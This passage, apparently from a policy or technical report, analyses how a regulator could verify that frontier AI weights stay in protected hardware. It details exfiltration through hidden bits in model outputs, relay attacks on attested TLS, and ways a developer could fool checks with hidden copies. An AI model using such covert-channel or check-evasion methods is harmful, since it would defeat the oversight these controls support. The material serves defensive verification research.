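Even software with no other exit has to send out answers. An attacker who controlled it could hide pieces of the weights in them, for example by choosing between two equally natural words to signal a 0 or a 1. The time this would take is easy to estimate:

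days = size of the weights in bits / (hidden bits per token × tokens the attacker collects per day)

In RAND's example, a frontier model compressed to half a terabyte is four trillion bits. Suppose a service produces a trillion tokens a day and the attacker, posing as ordinary customers, receives 1% of them. At one hidden bit per token, stealing all the weights would take 400 days, and stealing a quarter of them, which RAND warned might be enough for some models, would take 100.

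One proposed defence is for a verifier to recalculate a sample of the answers. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random. If the random numbers come from a recorded seed, anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed should get nearly the same answer, so the verifier can flag tokens that those inputs should not have produced. *EigenAI*, the design with the divided key, relies on the same principle. GPUs may add numbers in different orders and round them differently, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. An attacker could still hide information in those choices. If verification cut the leak to 0.01 bits per token, the theft in the example would take about 110 years.

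The server must not choose the seed, because it could try many seeds and pick one whose correctly computed answer carries the hidden message. The timing of replies can also carry information, and recalculation doesn't examine it. The verifier needs the weights too, so the checker also has to confirm custody there. Recalculation can't stop people from learning about a model through its correctly computed answers, and Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge extraction through prompts as a remaining gap in their design.

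The decryption key is a more serious problem because it's short. A typical key has 256 bits, and the encrypted weights may sit in ordinary storage. An attacker who had already copied the encrypted file could get the key out in only 256 tokens of output at one hidden bit per token, or 25,600 at one bit per 100 tokens. Limits on output therefore protect the weights only if the software that generates the answers can't read the key. A separate component could decrypt the weights and erase the key before the model starts answering.

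These defences are aimed at a thief who has broken into approved software, since a developer could simply keep the original file.

### Tying the evidence to the connection

A checker usually asks for evidence over a network, so it has to know that the evidence comes from the machine at the other end. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the client sends a public value g^x and the server sends g^y. Each combines the other's value with its own secret to compute a shared secret, g^xy, from which both derive encryption keys. The server also signs the handshake with a separate private key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this process.

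Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed designs in which the server's TEE produces its report during the handshake. They described the protocols mathematically and used ProVerif, a program that searches such descriptions for possible attacks. They tested seven choices for what the TEE puts in the report's free bytes to bind the evidence to the connection:

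| Contents of the free bytes | Where designers used it |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's Private Processing, as first published |
| A separate random number for attestation | No product named |
| A value derived from the client's opening message | No product named |
| The server's public signing key | No product named |
| The attestation number and the derived value | No product named |
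| The attestation number and the server's key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's revised specification |
| The attestation number, the server's key and the derived value | A draft internet standard |

All seven allowed a relay attack, in which the client accepts genuine evidence from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. If the free bytes contain only the client's random number, the attacker can forward that number to a genuine TEE and pass off the resulting report as its own. Including the server's public key blocks this version, because the attacker can't sign the handshake with the matching private key. But an attacker who has obtained the private key can pair the genuine report with its own g^y, sign the handshake and read everything the client sends. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential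 Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that none of the seven achieved even the weakest of three levels of binding, which links the evidence to the shared secret.

How much this matters depends on how easily an attacker can get the private key. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, accepted the finding on behalf of Cocos AI but argued that its protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE. That defence is reasonable when the attacker is a cloud operator, but in a custody check the developer may have written the software inside the TEE and could make it send the key to another machine. The developer could then answer the regulator's challenges from one compliant machine while its other servers ran something else. A code review could catch code that does this, so the security of the connection depends on the same review as the rest of the check.

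A companion paper, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), formally analyses two designs, including one from Intel, that replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. In these designs, the client learns what software the server runs but loses the certificate's evidence of whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server. A checker who wants to know about machines in a particular data centre would therefore also need a trustworthy list of the chips installed there to compare with the identifiers in the attestation reports.

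Vendors responded differently. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and the vulnerability record, CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, later announced a redesign that they say reaches the second level of binding. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived in July, and Privasys abandoned the approach in September. Meta changed its specification, but Sardar and colleagues still rated Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable that month. The security firm Trail of Bits had earlier reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. According to Sardar, that review used no formal methods, which suggests a checker shouldn't rely on an ordinary security review for this part of the design.

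Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objected to headlines that called confidential computing broken, because the flaw is in one way of combining attestation evidence with a connection and does not affect the hardware's signatures. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative that first verifies the TEE, then gives it a secret and uses that secret to set up the connection. This removes the relay through an unverified machine, but an attacker who could extract a signing key from the TEE might be able to extract the new secret too.

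Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the handshake, when the keys that protect application data already exist and the evidence can refer to them. The client must then send nothing sensitive until the check finishes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another repair, TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's g^y in the evidence. An attacker with a stolen signing key would then also need the secret y. But g^y is public, and Sardar and colleagues maintain that only a secret shared by both ends can prevent relays, so researchers do not yet agree whether attestation during the handshake can be made safe.

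### What repeated challenges add

Because attestation verifies only a workload's initial state, as *SoK* (2025), a study of trust in confidential virtual machines, notes, the checker has to keep asking. It can send new challenges at unpredictable times, so that the developer can't prepare for them. If the challenges arrive at random with an average gap of m, the chance that at least one falls within a lapse of length d is:

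p = 1 − e^(−d/m)

Copying half a terabyte of weights over a connection of ten gigabits a second takes about seven minutes. If the checker sends one challenge a day on average, it has less than a 0.5% chance of catching a machine that runs unapproved software for only that long. Sending one every five minutes on average raises the chance to about 74%. The machine must also answer within seconds, or the developer could restart it with the approved software before replying.

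A checker can do better by detecting restarts. The approved software could generate a new key pair each time it starts, keep the private key in protected memory, and include the public key in every report. If the public key has changed since the last challenge, the machine has restarted. The checker can then check the key broker's log for that interval to see whether any other software received the weights. With renewable authorisation, described earlier, the checker could issue a challenge at each renewal.

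*RealmEye* (2026), a system for inspecting confidential virtual machines on Arm processors while they run, illustrates why attestation after the handshake suits this purpose. The two sides can repeat the check periodically over one open connection, whereas with attestation only during the handshake they would have to reconnect each time.

Repeated challenges work poorly against an intruder who exploits a bug in approved software, because the machine doesn't restart, the launch measurement stays the same, and every answer looks correct. Inspecting memory while the machine runs, as in *RealmEye*, can reveal some intrusions that a launch measurement can't. The inspecting software also needs to be reviewed, since it can read memory that may contain the weights.

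### Checking without publishing the serving code

A developer can make a measurement meaningful without publishing its serving software. It could show the source code to reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. They could compile the code themselves and sign a statement that the measurement 7c1e belongs to a program with no unapproved way to export weights. The public log would contain only the measurement, the date and the signatures. Other checkers could then confirm that every machine runs a reviewed version, if they trust the reviewers. Reviewers from rival countries might satisfy a wider audience than one national regulator, although the developer would have to show its code to all of them.

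Compiling the code inside a TEE could spare reviewers from having to reproduce the build on their own machines. A public build program would take the secret source code and produce a report that ties its hash to the resulting measurement, much as Schnabl and colleagues attest to quantisation. Reviewers could then concentrate on reading the source code with that hash.

A more ambitious approach is to reduce the amount of code that anyone must trust. Schnabl and colleagues put public code in the measured image and run the model in a sandbox. A frontier developer could extend this by publishing a small program that obtains the key, loads the weights and controls every route out of the TEE. The developer's secret inference code would run in a sandbox without access to the key or the network. Checkers would need to examine the small program and the sandbox, and the developer could keep improving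 its inference code without a new review each time.

The sandbox would have to contain code from a developer with a strong motive to escape it, while letting that code use the GPU, whose drivers are large and complicated. Even if the sandbox held, secret inference code could hide pieces of the weights in its answers, so this approach depends on limiting how much information the answers can carry.

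## Copies of the weights outside protected hardware

Code reviews, reproducible builds and fresh challenges apply only to machines that the developer has declared to the checker. But a single plaintext copy anywhere outside the stated environments makes the custody claim false. Developers have ordinary reasons to make such copies at almost every stage of a model's life.

### Where readable copies arise

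The table is ordered by stage, from a model's training to its use. Its last column shows what public sources document and what is inferred from how engineers normally work.

| Stage | Why another copy arises | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | The training program saves its state regularly so that a crash doesn't lose the run | Inferred |
| Reinforcement learning | Machines that generate practice answers need each new version | Documented for one decentralised project, inferred for frontier developers |
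| Fine-tuning | Each specialised version starts from a copy and ends as a new file | Inferred |
| Evaluation | Test teams run unreleased versions, often on separate machines | Inferred |
| Interpretability research | Researchers read and change values inside the model | Inferred |
| Compressed versions | Smaller files are cheaper to serve | Documented as common |
| Backups | Teams insure against losing an expensive file | Risk documented, extent inferred |
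| Several clouds | Each provider's machines need the weights | Partnerships documented, location of copies inferred |
| Customer sites | Some customers run the model on their own machines | Product designs documented, number of copies inferred |
| Government systems | A classified network needs its own copy | One deployment documented |

Public sources seldom show whether anyone encrypted these copies or ran them in a TEE. The claim that they are readable is mostly an inference from how conventional servers work.

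Checkpoints are the easiest copies to overlook. *CloakLM* (2026), a design for hiding weights in GPU memory, assumes that weights are transient during training and stay on tightly controlled infrastructure. That assumption may be reasonable when defending against an outside thief, but developers save checkpoints so that they last. A developer that keeps one checkpoint a day during a 100-day training run ends up with 100 files. The last several may be nearly as capable as the finished model but have different hashes.

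Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from scored answers, quickly creates many copies of the model's weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained this way on machines around the world. Each machine that generates answers downloads the current checkpoint in pieces from relay servers, reassembles it, and discards it if its hash doesn't match a reference value. This check doesn't stop anyone from copying the correct weights. A frontier developer would presumably keep this traffic on its own network, but it still has to send new weights to many machines repeatedly.

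Interpretability researchers study a model's intermediate values to understand how it works internally. This conflicts directly with a locked-down trusted execution environment (TEE), because RAND's conditions for the code inside a TEE forbid it to output those values, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Compression creates further weight files. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that developers commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their original size.

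After training, the weights spread across organisations. elsiejang1 reports that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer with partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Not all of these chips can act as a trusted execution environment (TEE), so some copies of the weights are probably readable in memory whenever the model runs.

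One government copy is publicly known. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's *US Department of Energy collaboration* confirms the deployment and describes it as a shared resource for the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The weights are presumably on the classified network too, though neither account describes how the laboratory protects them. A foreign checker is unlikely to get access to Venado.

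Copies on customers' machines are hard to take back. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which deals with data protection, counts weights among the releases that a provider can't withdraw, even if it shared them only with a known partner. NVIDIA's reference architecture addresses this problem with attested key release. Encrypted copies still belong in the inventory because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, a thief can steal one and store it until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

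Developers may already keep lists of such copies. Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets, track them, and protect confidential weights, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). An inventory gives a checker specific claims to test, but it contains only what the developer chose to enter.

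### Why valid reports barely bear on a hidden copy

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that a verifier must check that a declaration is correct and that it is complete, meaning that the developer has left nothing out. Attestation can help with correctness by showing that a declared machine runs the declared software, but a report from that machine contains almost no information about completeness.

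Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the point precisely:

odds of a hidden copy after the reports = odds before × P(reports | hidden copy) / P(reports | no hidden copy)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. An honest developer runs approved software on its declared machines and sends valid reports, but a developer with an extra copy in a safe can do the same. The probability of valid reports is close to 1 in both cases, so the ratio is also close to 1. A checker who put the chance of a hidden copy at 10% beforehand should still put it at about 10% after one report or a million.

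The ratio may fall slightly below 1, because a developer with something to hide might be less willing to accept attestation. If it were nine-tenths as likely to accept as a developer with nothing to hide, the checker's estimate would fall from 10% to 9.1%. Further reports wouldn't lower the estimate again, because the developer chose only once whether to accept.

Evidence helps only to the extent that a hidden copy would have changed it. Suppose a whistleblower programme had a 40% chance of exposing a hidden copy within a year. A year of silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6, and the estimated probability that a hidden copy exists would fall from 10% to about 6%. The 40% figure may be optimistic. Baker and colleagues think methods that rely on personnel are unlikely to be robust against small-scale use of a frontier model, because so few people need to take part.

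### A terabyte on one drive

Consider a model with one trillion weights, each stored at 8 bits:

10¹² weights × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte solid-state drive, so the whole model would fill half of a consumer product.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 servers, and each sends a valid attestation report every hour. The checker receives 87.6 million reports a year, with no failures. But before the weights were encrypted, an engineer acting on management's instructions copied them to a drive, which took about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. The drive is now unplugged in a drawer. It runs no software and signs no reports, and its existence doesn't change the servers' reports. The developer's claim that every copy of the weights is on protected hardware is therefore false, even though attestation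 covers the entire fleet.

Using the copy doesn't take much equipment either. The weights need a terabyte of fast memory, which two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each can provide. If the weights are reduced to four bits each, the model fits in one such server, with some room for working data. That server would equal 0.01% of the declared fleet.

A remedy therefore has to cover the weights from the time they first became useful, and any models people later derive from them.

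### Training inside TEEs

The most thorough remedy is never to let plaintext weights exist outside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest performing training and all finishing steps inside a TEE, which then encrypts the weights for use. To support a custody claim, such a system would need roughly these steps:

1. Every training machine starts reviewed software in a TEE, and the machines verify one another's attestation reports.
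2. The software generates random starting weights and the encryption keys inside protected memory.
3. Weights travel between machines, and checkpoints go to storage, only in encrypted form.
4. Fine-tuning, testing and compression also run in TEEs, each taking an encrypted model and returning another.
5. The key broker releases the keys only to reviewed serving software.

Custody would then begin with random weights, which are worthless to a thief. The checker must confirm that training started from random weights or from a model already in custody. Otherwise, the developer could train the model elsewhere, load its weights into the program for a brief final stage, and present the result as a product of confidential training.

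This remedy works poorly for research. Training runs fail in unexpected ways, and engineers diagnose them by examining weights and intermediate values. Each new diagnostic tool would change the software's measurement and need another review. A custodian could let a few summary statistics out, but a reviewer would have to consider whether each one could be used to export weights. Hardware support and cost also limit the remedy's use.

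The developer would also still have the code and data used to train the model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing individual records from a trained model, examines whether replaying a training run can exactly reproduce the model and the internal state of the training algorithm. If that worked for a frontier model, a developer with the code, data and random seeds could recreate its weights outside the TEEs by repeating the training run. Keeping the seeds inside protected memory would block an exact replay, but the developer could still train a similar model from the same code and data. The custody claim would remain true because it covers only the original weights.

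Derived models remain in custody only if every later operation follows the same rules. Exporting a version in plaintext for an interpretability team would end custody of that version, however well the TEEs had protected the models it came from. Signed records could at least show which models were derived from which. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of records from the training data to each answer. For a compressed model, the record would link the hashes of the original and compressed files, as Schnabl and colleagues' system does, and add the size of the compression error in each layer. An unusually large error could suggest that someone had altered the model during compression.

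Sharif's proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and was due to expire in October 2026. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who compromises the provider's root key could forge the whole chain. In a custody check, the provider is the developer under suspicion, who already holds that key. The developer could also make a derived model without recording it. *Unlearning at Scale* notes a similar limit: its records can't constrain a malicious operator who controls both a file and its recorded hash.

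A developer could adopt confidential training for its next model, but the checker would have to rely on other evidence for models that already exist.

### Destroying the plaintext

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a less demanding approach, in which the developer trains on hardened but conventional servers, then encrypts the finished weights and immediately destroys the unencrypted ones. They call the training part "best-effort". This approach lets engineers work as usual and gives a thief less time to find an unencrypted copy.

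An outside checker who relies on the destruction of copies outside protected hardware has to assume that nobody made another copy between the first useful checkpoint and the destruction, a period that could last months. An inspector can confirm from a hash that a drive contains the model and then watch a technician shred it, but this doesn't show whether other copies exist. Fine-tuned and compressed versions also have to be destroyed, along with every backup.

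Hardware can make erasure more reliable on a single device. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traced how NVIDIA's GPUs clear memory in confidential mode. The memory manager divides a large region into chunks and signs an erase command for each. A security engine in the GPU checks the signature, writes zeros over the chunk and signals that it has finished. This stops the next program on that GPU from reading leftover weights, but it doesn't erase copies on disks or other machines.

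A proof of erasure would let a checker test a device without trusting its software. The checker fills the device's entire storage with random data and then asks for parts of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly kept the weights would have had to discard some of the new data to make room. If it discarded a fraction f, the chance that at least one of n random requests exposes it is:

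p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

On a server with 100 terabytes of storage, a one-terabyte model takes up 1%, and about 460 requests would expose it with 99% probability. If the developer had compressed the model to one bit per weight, it would take up 125 gigabytes, and the checker would need about 3,700 requests, which is still practical. Sending the random data would take a little over two hours at 100 gigabits a second, and the server could do no other work during that time.

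The checker has to know the device's true capacity, so it may need to open the case and look for extra drives. It also has to disconnect the device from other storage, or set a time limit too short for the device to fetch the missing data. Even then, a successful proof shows only that this device has no room for the weights, and a drive that wasn't tested could still hold a copy.

A false claim of destruction could have legal consequences in Europe. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, requires signatories to maintain their security measures for a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. A developer that wrongly treated a model as deleted might stop protecting copies that still existed.

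### Limits on outgoing data

A checker can also measure how much data leaves a data centre over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, whatever method they used. In the paper's example, 10 gigabytes is 1% of the model. Unlike a search for known hashes, this limit also applies to derived models, because it doesn't depend on recognising files.

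A limit on outgoing data gives less protection the further a thief can compress the weights. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged file and repair it later. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight by replacing small groups of weights with entries from a shared codebook and encoding the remaining errors in the same way. They then repaired the model by training it on a billion tokens, after which it scored 54.9% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

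Their results for a model with seven billion weights were weaker. At 1.52 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although they used only 50 million tokens to repair it. They suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test the restored model. It is therefore uncertain how small a frontier model could become and remain useful. It would be prudent to base any limit on a size well below the four bits per weight of the earlier example.

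Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if outgoing traffic were limited to what customers need. In their scenario, a thief with 200,000 accounts hides data in a tenth of the traffic they receive. The target has 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier estimate for weights hidden in answers, but it also covers compression and images:

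| Daily output per account | Days for the full file | Days at 1/32 of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 188 |
| The same text and one image | 118 | 4 |

Images make such a difference because they contain far more data than text. A developer could therefore keep its language model behind a low-bandwidth connection and produce images elsewhere. It could also compress the text before sending it, since text compresses better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable models answer only questions that need a few bits, while a weaker model outside the barrier writes the full reply.

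Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a physical limit on how fast data can leave a group of chips. The chips in each group, for example 128 of them, would have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text but not the data that chips exchange during large-scale training. The limit is meant to stop separate groups from secretly training a model together, but it would also slow the export of weights.

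Physical access is the main weakness for a custody claim. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude an insider who can copy weights to a USB drive, which is essentially how the engineer in the example took the model. A network limit would have to come with searches at the doors and a count of every drive that enters or leaves. The limit would also have to be in force before the first useful checkpoint existed.

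A developer that uses several clouds and supplies government sites will regularly send whole models out of the building for legitimate reasons, so the checker can't treat every terabyte-sized transfer as a theft. The checker would need a record, kept by someone other than the developer, that matches each transfer to a declared recipient and shows that the file was encrypted. Each recipient would then need its own exit controls.

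### Accounting for compute

If a verifier can't find a copy of the weights, it might look for the computing power needed to use them. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach in which the developer keeps a register of what its AI chips have done. The verifier reruns a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and confirms that the results match. It then adds up the chips' time and checks that the unexplained part is too small for a violation.

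Sensors outside the chips could test the register. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks workloads using the electrical current a GPU draws. One classifier distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on model families that were not in its training data. Another check is trained only on the declared work and flags anything else. An operator could try to corrupt that check by running hidden training while the verifier records the reference signal.

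These methods are mainly meant to catch undeclared training, which is a much larger activity than keeping a copy. A copy on a disconnected drive uses no compute. Baker and colleagues chose to account for compute because it needs a lot of space and power, while stored data needs very little. They set their threshold at thousands of advanced chips running for several months. In the example, a sensor system with a 1% margin of error could miss the equivalent of 800 of the fleet's 80,000 GPUs, enough to run the hidden model on 100 servers at once.

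Accounting would still make it harder for a dishonest developer to serve a hidden copy of the model to millions of people, or to recreate destroyed weights by repeating the training run. It would do much less to prevent compression or light fine-tuning, because these need comparatively little computing power. To support a claim about all frontier models, the accounts would also have to go back to each model's original training run.

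No government has such accounts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Cloud companies' billing records fill part of the gap but don't include machines that a developer owns.

Baker and colleagues see a possible way to verify containment at small scale. Security features in every AI chip, or devices that intercept traffic between chips, might show that copies of a model stay encrypted and that only other monitored chips can decrypt them. The same rule would then cover all the chips, including those in research machines. But this would verify containment only if no unencrypted copy had left before the rule took effect and nobody had enough unmonitored chips to run a copy.

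### The case for partial coverage

The best argument for attesting only some copies is that it helps an honest developer guard against theft. Suppose a developer serves a model from 20 sites and trains it at two more. Without TEEs, an intruder or corrupt employee at any of the 22 sites might reach plaintext weights. If the serving machines hold the weights only inside TEEs, and the TEEs work, the two training sites become the easiest targets, and the developer can concentrate its guards, searches and limits on outgoing data there. Scher and Thiergart similarly recommend using strong security to keep weights in one data centre and then monitoring it closely, because monitoring all use of a model requires knowing where every copy is.

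Baker and colleagues caution that a cheat will choose the least protected route, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. This applies fully to a developer's management, which can choose among all the routes and would pick the drive, but less to a thief, who has to use whatever access is available. An employee at a serving site, for example, can't simply steal from a training site on another continent.

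Partial coverage can also expose a developer to punishment if it lies. A statement that a company protects its weights with advanced security is hard to disprove. A signed declaration could instead list the hash of each version, every site that has held plaintext, the date the developer destroyed that plaintext, and the executive responsible. One drive, transfer record or internal message could then prove the declaration false. Employees would know which facts mattered, and a court or regulator would have a specific statement to judge.

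Watermarks could help connect a leaked copy to such a declaration. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in the weights of one layer, with room for the time and place of origin. Adding it took a tenth of a second on a GPU, and they could still read it without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test deliberate removal. If each declared copy had its own label, and an outside custodian kept the list, the label on a stolen copy might show which site it came from. A copy without a label would suggest that someone had taken it before labelling or had erased the label.

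A developer that wanted an up-to-date secret copy would also have to repeat the deception with each release, because old models lose value as better ones appear. If each concealment had an independent 10% chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one discovery over ten models would be 65%. A listed company facing heavy penalties might find that risk unacceptable.

A government might accept the risk of being caught lying about a hidden copy of a model's weights. If the model is dangerous enough, one copy could be worth more to the government than any later penalty, and exposing the lie wouldn't bring the copy back under control.

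## Chip makers, cloud operators and governments as trusted parties

Attested key release and repeated challenges both rely on the signature on an attestation report. The signature shows that someone with a particular secret key produced the report. Whether a checker should believe the report depends on the companies that created the key, certified it and wrote the firmware that handles it, and on who can pressure those companies.

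In the servers described so far, those companies are AMD or Intel for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that SEV-SNP frees a customer from having to trust many parties in the cloud but requires a great deal of trust in AMD. The customer must believe that AMD put no back door in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, writes firmware without exploitable flaws and issues authentic certificates.

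### Where each vendor's signature comes from

AMD keeps its root keys in tamper-resistant devices and uses them only to sign the intermediate keys. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), an online service creates the certificates for individual chips on request rather than storing them. Customers can request certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet, which lets them install updates without waiting.

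AMD can probably reproduce its chips' signing keys. A chip uses its fused secret to calculate a different private key for each firmware version, and the matching public key comes from the private one. For Milan processors, requests to AMD's key service can specify about 537 million combinations of version numbers per chip (128 × 128 × 128 × 256). AMD is unlikely to have calculated all those public keys in advance, so the service almost certainly holds each chip's secret or something equivalent. The service runs on tamper-resistant devices, so AMD's employees may be unable to read the secrets. But whoever controls those devices could probably use them to sign a report for software that the chip never ran.

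AMD also offers a different kind of signing key to cloud companies that don't want customers to identify individual chips. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a key specific to a cloud company and firmware version. AMD derives it from a 256-bit seed that it holds for each combination of cloud company and processor type. The certificate names the cloud company instead of the chip, so a checker can't use it to count machines or match them against an inventory. Anyone who extracted such a key from one machine could also sign reports for the company's other machines with the same processor type and firmware version. A custody check should therefore require the chip-specific key.

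In an Intel machine with one processor, the key that certifies the attestation key comes from that processor's fused secret. Large GPU servers often have two processors, which establish shared keys during assembly. Intel has no record of those keys beforehand, so the machine sends them, encrypted, to Intel's registration service. The service checks that each processor is genuine and in good standing, and verifiers then rely on Intel's assurance that the whole machine is trustworthy.

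Intel may keep a copy of the shared keys, depending on how the owner registers the machine. If the owner registers it directly, Intel stores the keys. If the owner registers it indirectly, by sending the same data with a request for a certificate, Intel says it discards the keys as soon as it has derived the public key it needs. A flag in the certificate, called CachedKeys, records whether Intel stored them. A checker could accept only certificates in which the flag is "false", but would still be relying on Intel's word that it discarded the keys.

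Outsiders have to take Intel's word about other secrets too. One customer could not confirm that Intel had no copy of the key that protects stored data, and was told that Intel removes all traces of it after manufacture. That key doesn't sign attestation reports. Intel's attestation relies on a separate fused key, the root provisioning key, and heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Intel no longer publishes any documentation on it.

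NVIDIA fuses an identity key into each GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how the GPU mixes its fused secret with hashes of its firmware to create an attestation key, then signs that key's certificate with the identity key. Three more certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root. NVIDIA also signs the firmware, publishes the reference values for approved versions, and runs the service that verifiers use to check whether a certificate is still valid. A verifier who follows NVIDIA's procedure correctly therefore relies on NVIDIA at every step.

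### What could go wrong at each link

| Link and who controls it | What that party could do | Would an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the chip (vendor) | Keep a copy and sign reports for software that never ran | No, because the signature would be valid |
| Root certificate (vendor) | Certify a key that belongs to no real chip | Only by comparing chip identifiers with a trusted inventory |
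| Key-distribution service (vendor) | Give one checker a false certificate, or fail to withdraw a bad one | Perhaps, if checkers compare the public keys they receive |
| Firmware (vendor) | Sign a special version that leaks secrets or misreports measurements | Sometimes, if the report contains a hash of the firmware |
| Verification service (vendor or cloud company) | Approve bad evidence | Yes, if the checker keeps the original evidence and tests it independently |
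| Physical host (cloud company or developer) | Attack a running machine | Rarely, from the reports alone |

A developer needs the vendor's help to do any of the things in the first four rows, unless it can break the hardware. A vendor's signature is valuable in a custody check mainly because a developer that wants to lie about its declared machines has to recruit a second company or find a flaw in that company's products. Shen and Qin found such a flaw in AMD's Milan chips and extracted the chips' root secret using software alone (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026).

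Firmware altered by the vendor would be easier to detect on NVIDIA's GPUs than on AMD's processors. NVIDIA's reports contain hashes of firmware components, so altered firmware should produce an unfamiliar hash, unless NVIDIA also altered the code that takes the measurements. AMD's reports identify the security processor's firmware by version numbers, and the key that signs the reports depends on those same numbers. If AMD signed an altered build with an ordinary version number, the reports would look normal.

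AMD also has no precise way to withdraw trust from one chip. A standard revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, but AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for a compromised chip, but those it has already issued are valid for seven years, so verifiers would have to share their own list of chips to reject.

A vendor can also know about a flaw long before checkers do. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first stage of their attack on January 6, 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until May 12, a common arrangement that gives vendors time to prepare a fix. But during those four months, checkers had no reason to doubt reports from the affected chips, and anyone who learned of the flaw privately had an advantage over the checkers.

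Checkers can avoid depending on a verification service by verifying the attestation reports themselves. When Intel combines CPU and GPU results, it places NVIDIA's signed verdict inside its own, but the checker still needs the original reports to check whether either verdict is wrong. Intel's verdicts can also change as it learns of flaws. In April 2026, for example, Intel (2026) said it would update its attestation service to refer to a security advisory for a potentially affected platform. A checker should therefore record which version of the vendor's rules produced each verdict.

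*Security Model*, written by the AI developer Cohere for customers of its encrypted AI service, excludes Cohere and the cloud provider from the trusted parties. The trusted parties include the CPU maker, NVIDIA, and Intel's verification service, which customers can choose to check with a second Intel service. Cohere's own code is open to audit, but some low-level firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform are closed, so customers still have to trust some of the cloud provider's software even though the provider is officially untrusted.

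### The cloud company's two roles

A cloud company both administers the machines and houses them. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the company as administrator, but, as Asad and colleagues point out, its users must still trust the company as physical host not to attach probes to the memory or tamper with the chip's power supply.

This division makes some sense for an ordinary customer. Someone who breaks into the cloud's management software from abroad can attack thousands of machines at once, while a physical attack takes time, equipment and access to a particular machine. The cloud company can use guards, cameras and locked cages to stop a technician from attacking a machine, but those measures don't restrain the company's management, which controls the guards.

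A cloud company that is independent of the developer can be useful for a custody check. If the developer rents the company's machines, the developer's staff may never enter the building, so a physical attack would need the company's cooperation. The company also has its own records of the machines it rented out, the chips they contain and the data that left them. But the checker needs evidence that the attested machine is in that company's building, because a genuine chip could be anywhere.

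When a developer moves its servers from a cloud company's data centre into its own, the developer provides the guards instead of the cloud company. The attestation reports may look exactly the same, including the measurements and AMD signatures. A checker would have to replace the cloud company with resident inspectors, seals or cameras that the developer doesn't control.

### When the signer has a stake in the model

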